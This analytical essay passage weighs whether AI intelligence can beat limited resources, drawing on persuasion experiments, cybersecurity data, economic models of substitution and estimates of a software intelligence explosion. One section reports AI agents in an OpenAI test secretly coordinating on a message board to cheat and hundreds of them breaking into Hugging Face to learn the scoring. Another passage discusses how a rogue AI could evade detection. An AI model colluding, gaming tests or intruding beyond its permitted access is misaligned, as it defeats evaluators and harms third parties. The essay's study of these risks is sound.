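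The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say, with no sign that each sentence was more persuasive than a good debater's. The AI is still the better persuader in practice, at least in written conversations between strangers, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already near the limit at persuasion.

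Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A change of opinion is also poor evidence that somebody will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses and found that a short conversation with an AI could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition also takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result is weak evidence of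 whether AI could persuade a soldier to disobey an order.

All these participants were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own chances to raise the subject. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For some, it spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

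The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with quiet persuasion, which could be due to chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation. During the eight weeks, the chatbot brought up the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

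A company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, by training the model to persuade or steering it on many topics, though they point out that this would be easier to detect. Their experiment still counts against the idea that greater skill at persuasion can replace an audience. The company in this scenario already has a considerable resource, a popular chatbot, and it still cannot make people sit through an argument.

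### Breaking into computer systems

Skill can replace resources most directly in computer security. A mistake in the software can let an attacker into a network even if its owner has a thousand times the attacker's budget. The owner has to protect every system because the attacker needs only one that is open. If an organisation has 200 systems and each independently has a 1% chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

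In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored.

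The agents had no money, legal authority or human accomplices, but they still got into another company's systems. Hundreds joined within hours, far faster than a human gang could recruit and brief its members. They did start with some resources, though, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. The investigators did not assess how far the break-in went. Getting in and taking data gives an attacker much less power than controlling a company, let alone a country.

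Attackers have many software flaws to choose from. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that are exploited holds at 1.4%, the number exploited has roughly doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 of the 100,222 flaws in the newer total. Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

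Still, AI has not made attacks rise faster than discoveries of software flaws. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Many of those people are defenders, who can search their own code before an attacker does.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the owners of the affected machines install it. Google's researchers say that this year's rise in exploitation comes mainly from attackers quickly building attacks on already published flaws, so a fix helps only those who install it in time. Defenders' resources matter again here, because an organisation with more engineers can patch more flaws before attackers use them.

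### Turning access into control

Skill best makes up for fewer resources when exploiting the other side's mistakes is enough to win. Blitz chess players make such mistakes in complicated positions, and so do companies that leave thousands of security flaws unrepaired. The side with more resources does better when it can slow the contest down, simplify it and get help. For example, a bank that notices an intruder in time can disconnect its servers, cancel transfers and restore its records from a backup.

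titotal expects that people would hold an enormous advantage over a rogue AI system if they caught it early, because it would still depend on them for electricity and computers. It is hard, they write, to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". But people can use that advantage only if they know there is something to attack. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A system that was trying to hide might be considerably harder to catch.

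An intruder could also use access to gain resources, for example by stealing money and renting computers with it. This is probably the most important difference between a real contest and chess, where Leela has to play on without its rook. But some resources are much harder to steal over a network. An AI system could copy the design of an advanced chip in minutes, but it would still need a factory, materials, electricity and people or robots to make it.

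## What production needs besides intelligence

A chip design and a chip factory are each worth little without the other. Economists call such inputs complements, because having more of one raises the value of the other. Nearly all production combines intelligence with physical inputs such as machines, materials and energy. The extra output from better AI therefore depends on how easily intelligence can replace those physical inputs.

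### Measuring how easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another. Suppose machines become 1% more expensive relative to intelligence. If firms then use 0.5% fewer machines for each unit of intelligence, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2% fewer, it is 2.

A standard formula for output is

Y = (0.5·I^ρ + 0.5·P^ρ)^(1/ρ).

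Here Y is output, I is the amount of intelligence, P is the amount of physical input, and ρ determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When I and P are both 1, output is also 1.

With ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2IP/(I + P). If P stays at 1 while I rises from 1 to 10, output rises from 1 to only 20/11, or about 1.82, and it approaches 2 as I grows without limit. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of I × P, so a hundredfold rise in intelligence gives ten times the output. The table shows other cases, all with P fixed at 1.

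| Elasticity | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Output with unlimited I | Physical input's share of income at I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 | 56% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No ceiling | 24% |

If the elasticity is below 1, output always has a limit, but that limit may be very high. At 0.9, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by 512. People who argue that AI will run into physical limits therefore need to show that the elasticity is well below 1, since a value only slightly below 1 would still allow an enormous change.

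The last column assumes that each unit of an input is paid what an extra unit would add to output, as in a competitive market. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in intelligence raises the physical input's share of income from 50% to 91%, and its owners' income more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.65. The owners of intelligence supply ten times as much, but their income falls from 0.5 to 0.17 because the price of intelligence drops so far.

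A company that owned both the AI and the factories would earn income from both. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical capital to become the main bottleneck once AI can do every essential task, and its share of income to rise towards 100%. They count computers and robots as physical capital, so on their view an AI company with its own data centres already owns some of the scarce input.

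### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, however much thought they take. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and a formula like the one above combines the output of the two sectors.

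More intelligence lets the physical sector waste less, but it adds nothing further once workers and machines are performing as well as they physically can. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely smart brain, who would still miss some balls because muscles can move only so fast.

Kording and Marinescu's best evidence comes from computers. The price of computation has halved about every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. An input can become much cheaper without the rest of the economy growing at the same pace. But those computers could do only a small part of the intelligence sector's work, so AI may have a larger effect. Kording and Marinescu also mention a study of gifted children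 that turned away two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. This is consistent with the benefits of intelligence saturating, but an unreliable test would explain it equally well.

The model also tracks wages, which matter for power because workers whom employers need can refuse to work. As AI takes over tasks in the intelligence sector, people move into physical jobs. Cheap intelligence makes those jobs more productive, which raises wages, but the added competition for jobs lowers them. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall.

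That rise and fall in wages depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Kording and Marinescu write that there is "no direct measurement" of how easily the two sectors' products replace each other, so they borrow a value of 0.6 from estimates for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They chose two other numbers, including the physical sector's weight in total output, because those values make wages rise and then fall. When they raise that weight from 0.2 to 0.35, wages keep rising until automation is complete.

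The main simulation also holds the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. If AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. Marinescu warns in Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. This warning is therefore best read as one possibility. Kording says of the rise and fall in wages, "This isn't a prediction".

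The ceiling on output also depends on the physical sector's weight. If both sectors start with an output of 1 and the elasticity is 0.6, unlimited intelligence would multiply total output by about 5 when the physical sector's weight is 0.35, by 11 when it is 0.2, and by 32 when it is 0.1. Even if Kording and Marinescu are right that the returns to intelligence saturate, an economy could grow very large before they do.

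A lead in AI is worth less if the elasticity is low. Suppose two countries have the same physical inputs, but one has 100 units of intelligence and the other has 10. The leader produces only 9% more at an elasticity of 0.5, but seven times as much at an elasticity of 2. On the podcast High Variance, Marinescu discussed why being first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, may matter less than people think. The saturation model supports this for output, but 9% more output could still include a decisive weapon.

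### Production as a chain of tasks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti divide production into many tasks instead of two sectors. They call the tasks "weak links" because each is essential and the scarcest one limits the whole. Even if machines did every task but one in infinite amounts, the last one would still limit output. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper.

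Jones and Tonetti use this model to estimate how much of past growth came from giving machines new tasks. They find that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

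They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the model stops working at that point.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take such bottlenecks. Growth forecasts also depend on how fast automation comes. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who expects automation sooner, predicts at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Someone can accept the whole theory of weak links and still expect explosive growth if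 they think AI and robots will soon be able to do all the tasks.

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can rise forever if enough tasks remain too complex for machines, but they eventually collapse if few such tasks remain.

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to be extremely capable and to keep improving very fast, but thinks it will add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also warns that weak links may make AI's dangers arrive sooner. If every link is essential, breaking one can do great damage, and someone could use an AI system that excels only at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Unlike a producer, an attacker doesn't have to wait until AI can do everything else. Someone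 could also threaten such an attack to gain power over people who depend on the system.

### Working around the limits

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Experiments are slow, and complex or chaotic systems are unpredictable. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. People and institutions impose constraints, from the rules on clinical trials to a reluctance to change habits. Finally, physical laws restrict, among other things, how many transistors fit on a chip.

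He thinks all of these except physical laws become less rigid over time, as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". In the formula, intelligence can do this in two ways. It can increase P, for example by speeding up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. It can also make P easier to replace, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Such a discovery would change the elasticity that an economist measures.

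Amodei's main evidence comes from biology, where a few discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells, arguably account for most of the progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

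This is an informed guess by a former biologist. Some of the 25 years probably went on experiments that had to come first, and it is easy to see afterwards which old observation was important. The CRISPR case still shows that an idea can be missing for years when the physical ingredients already exist. But it is weak evidence about how quickly a discovery reaches patients, because researchers running clinical trials have to wait for human bodies to respond.

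A critic quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that other factors will limit the effect. This may be right for drug trials, but it is less convincing where the main obstacle is that nobody has had the right idea yet, because a much smarter system might find it quickly.

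### When programmers get faster

Software needs few physical inputs beyond computers, so one might expect AI to meet few bottlenecks there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, including agents that work on their own, developers

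- wrote about 17 times as many lines of code
- saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, an increase of 180%
- worked on 1.5 times as many projects
- published 1.3 times as many releases.

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product, because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Finding users may be the next bottleneck. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but MIT Sloan reported that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

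An elasticity of 0.25 is weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it looks, because it concerns human effort, most of it mental, and better AI may be able to do that work too. There are already signs of this in programming. Early tools, which only completed the line a programmer was typing, raised releases by 10%, and agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer added another 20%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company with the same bottleneck. In June 2025, its technology chief told the engineers to double their output of pull requests, or proposed code changes, within a year. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% and that other changes across the company account for the rest of the increase.

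Reviewers could not keep up because the company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by letting AI review the code. The share of changes that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

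This is a small example of intelligence getting around a limit, and it took less than a year. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. He and his colleagues also note that they could not measure how much the extra code was worth. A stable rate of reversals is a crude measure of quality, especially when fewer people are looking for mistakes.

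### A trial in a laboratory

Work with cells and liquids better shows what happens when people have to carry out an AI's advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half were randomly chosen to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instructors on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

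Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), although chance could explain the gap. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if they mostly needed to see how to move their hands.

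In the trial, AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but this is weak evidence about how much AI helps. Because only nine people finished, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Some of the failures also came from bad advice, since the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, and those available in December 2026 are far more capable than the ones in the trial. But even a model that made no mistakes would have to explain to a beginner how to keep a dish of cells free of contamination.

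### What cheap robots would change

The main objection to all these models is that they rely on elasticities measured with today's technology. Machines are hard to substitute for people in physical work partly because robots are clumsy and expensive. A reader of Kording's essay suggested that poor control software is the main limit on robots. If so, better AI would improve robots almost as fast as it improves everything else, and the physical sector would no longer be separate from the intelligence sector.

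Kording and Marinescu note that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but that the decline has slowed a great deal. The price of AI, by contrast, halves about every six months. They add that if robots did take over much physical work, the two sectors could be redefined as tasks for machines and tasks for humans, and the model would work as before.

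This change might overturn the model's conclusion, even though the equations would still hold. Output levels off in the model because the physical side grows slowly. If the human side shrank to a few tasks that people could do without, or do differently, it would no longer limit output very much. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between individual tasks is fixed, but the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole changes when firms can automate more tasks. An estimate from factories where people do most of the delicate work may therefore be a poor guide to factories where robots do it.

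Even cheap robots would need metal, energy and somewhere to work, but those inputs can grow. In the formula, doubling both intelligence and physical input doubles output, so the ceiling rises with P. Kording and Marinescu report that capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, the ceiling would double about every 21 years. Robots that could build more robots might make growth of 20% a year possible, which would double the ceiling in less than four years.

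Cheap robots would also change who benefits from physical bottlenecks. As long as robots are poor substitutes for people, the owners of AI need the labor of electricians and nurses, who can ask for higher pay or refuse to work. If robots could do those jobs cheaply, the scarce inputs would be things like land, ore and power stations, and most workers own very little of those.

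## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

The case for a fast takeoff usually starts with software, because an AI company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns almost at once, while mines, power stations and robot factories take years to build. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms and training data. If AI builds better AI and progress keeps accelerating without added chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

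Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that such an explosion is plausible. They also examined two major obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let R be research effort. In a standard model of research, software grows at the rate

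g = k · R^λ · A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ shows how far added effort speeds up research. It is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the speed. The exponent β shows how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 0.5, the same effort produces growth about 29% slower each time software doubles.

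While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles R, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

g = k · A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how long progress would take if the first doubling took three months and λ were 0.6.

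| λ/β | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 50 months | 8.5 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. If automation made research eight times faster at the outset, those doublings would take just under three months with a ratio of 1.2 and a little over six months with a ratio of 0.8. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even with a ratio below 1, where it slows over time. The ratio matters more later on, because above 1 the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time. Real software would have to reach some other limit first.

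### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history. If effort and software both grow steadily, the ratio equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives a ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including one from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

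| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

Davidson and Houlden reach their figure of 1.2 through a series of adjustments. They start with 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. They raise the result to 4 to include methods that improve a model after its main training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for new methods on ever larger machines. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns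 get worse as software approaches its limits. Without the two increases, the first two reductions would lower 1.4 to about 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden use this ratio to simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. The simulation leaves out any pauses for people to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden call it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

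Tadepalli's model doesn't assume full automation, but two conditions must both hold for research to accelerate without more chips. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can do, or a fixed number of chips gets spread more thinly as the list of those tasks grows. It also has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough, or they will limit overall progress. The second condition looks easier to meet. Its central value is 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values that are too low.

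Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, since the data are poor and come from the past. Most of the uncertainty that could be resolved comes from one input, the growth of efficiency, on which published estimates differ tenfold. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

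### Experiments need chips too

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run the AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so if a company had a million AI researchers and no spare chips, their experiments would have to wait.

A simple way to include experiments is to write research effort as

R = L^α · C^(1−α),

where L is thinking, by people or AI, and C is the supply of chips for experiments. If C stays fixed while L rises in step with A, the ratio that has to exceed 1 becomes λα/β. Davidson and Houlden use α = 0.5 in this formula. Their imagined company has 900 times as much thinking as before, but the formula makes its research only about 15 times faster.

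Estimates from history also need a correction, because laboratories added chips and staff at the same time. Dividing progress by the growth in staff therefore credits the staff with some of what the chips did. If both had grown equally fast, α = 0.5 would halve Tadepalli's 1.07. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives chips a weight of two-thirds, which cuts the ratio about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories have not been able to do more such experiments than before, and extra experiments cannot explain much of the past progress.

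### McGrew's ceiling

Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI and now runs the industrial start-up Arda, expects the loop to run out of chips almost immediately. He made this argument in an interview on the No Priors podcast, which InternetUA reported in the Ukrainian article *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world", 2026).

McGrew thinks AI research is limited by chips rather than by researchers' time. When he led research at OpenAI in 2024, the constraints were the supply of chips, where they were and how they were networked. He therefore rejects the argument, made by some people in Silicon Valley, that automating 90% of researchers' work would make progress ten times faster and automating 99% would make it a hundred times faster. He estimates that chips are now used for new discoveries about 35% as well as they could be.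 Full automation might raise that to 90%, a gain of about 2.6 times (90/35), which he compares to the step from GPT-4o to models that reason before they answer, such as o3. Raising it further to 99% would add only another 10%.

In the growth formula, R therefore rises 2.6-fold once and then stays constant. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress would become about 1.8 times as fast. It would return to its old pace by the time software was three times better, because ideas would have become harder to find.

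McGrew's figures imply that even perfect use of the chips would make them only 2.9 times as productive. The formula R = L^α · C^(1−α) has no such ceiling, because its elasticity of substitution is always 1. The more general formula from the section on production has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. The table applies the general formula to research, with equal weights on thinking and chips, and shows the fastest possible software progress if thinking were unlimited and the chips stayed fixed.

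| Elasticity between thinking and chips | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

McGrew's ceiling corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Epoch AI has also argued that chips could stop a software explosion, and it pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing.

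In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought argues that such values are too low for AI research. He considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, because AI researchers could design experiments better, stop the bad ones early and run smaller ones, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to machines, and they cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

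Davidson's best reply is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. If so, McGrew's "best possible" use of a chip keeps getting better, and a laboratory could go from 35% to 90% of today's optimum and still have plenty of room to improve. McGrew could answer that the informative experiments are those on the largest models, which also keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of experiments the world could run near that size fell over the past decade, but algorithms did not progress more slowly as a result.

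He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a limited supply of chips would hardly slow an explosion in its early stages but could slow it later. His estimate of 10–40% is for a very large jump within a year, equivalent to having 100,000 times as much computing power for training, with no new hardware.

Davidson's colleague James Tillman is less sure about small experiments. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, he points to breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might test the next such idea, see no benefit and discard it.

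Tillman's doubt also weakens Davidson's point about the past decade. The largest models kept growing, so researchers could keep trying ideas at sizes nobody had tested. A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose that advantage. Davidson and Houlden allow for this when they lower their ratio from 3 to 1.7, but they base the size of the reduction on two measurements of progress in image recognition, which may be a poor guide to language models.

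Tillman also doubts one estimate of how far software could improve. The estimate relies on a formula relating a language model's performance to its size and training data, and implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

### Evidence from the laboratories' spending

One way to estimate the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is to look at how companies respond to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by buying many more chips per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity this way for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024.

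Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured the computing input. When they used raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so thinking could readily replace chips. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They find an intelligence explosion plausible in the first case. In the second, it would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

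The data are too limited to show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. That assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate in particular deserves little weight. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests a better method, which is to give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much smaller budgets slow their work.

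### How much AI speeds up research now

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

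METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

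Other figures from the laboratories are much larger, but they do not measure the speed of research. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents. Staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity (O'Shei, 2026, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*), but the models improved only about twice as fast.

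One would expect such a gap if coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project, and the rest goes to things like choosing the question and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the old time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 2. Faster coders also submit more experiments, which can lengthen the wait for chips.

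OpenAI's figures can be misread in the same way. In August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days of research output, but effort is an input, and agents can spend it on bad ideas. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output, though it doesn't show how much anyone learned from them.

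The share of work that AI does has risen even faster. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Narayanan argued in September that automating tasks is a long way from faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He notes that many software companies released products only moderately faster when AI began to write nearly all their code. People still had to do the work that nobody could specify as a task. He also worries that researchers using similar models will end up with similar ideas.

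METR's result is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, because it concerns how fast the models improved rather than how busy the researchers were. But the index covers mostly well-specified tasks, and models may improve faster on these than on the loosely defined work Narayanan has in mind.

Patel, who in May expected automated firms to compete in fairly ordinary ways, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI may be only a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He bases this partly on AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. Much AI research can be checked this way, since anyone can measure whether a new method beats the old one. But a computer can often check a proof with little computing power, while testing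 a training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so AI research probably can't advance as fast as the results in mathematics suggest.

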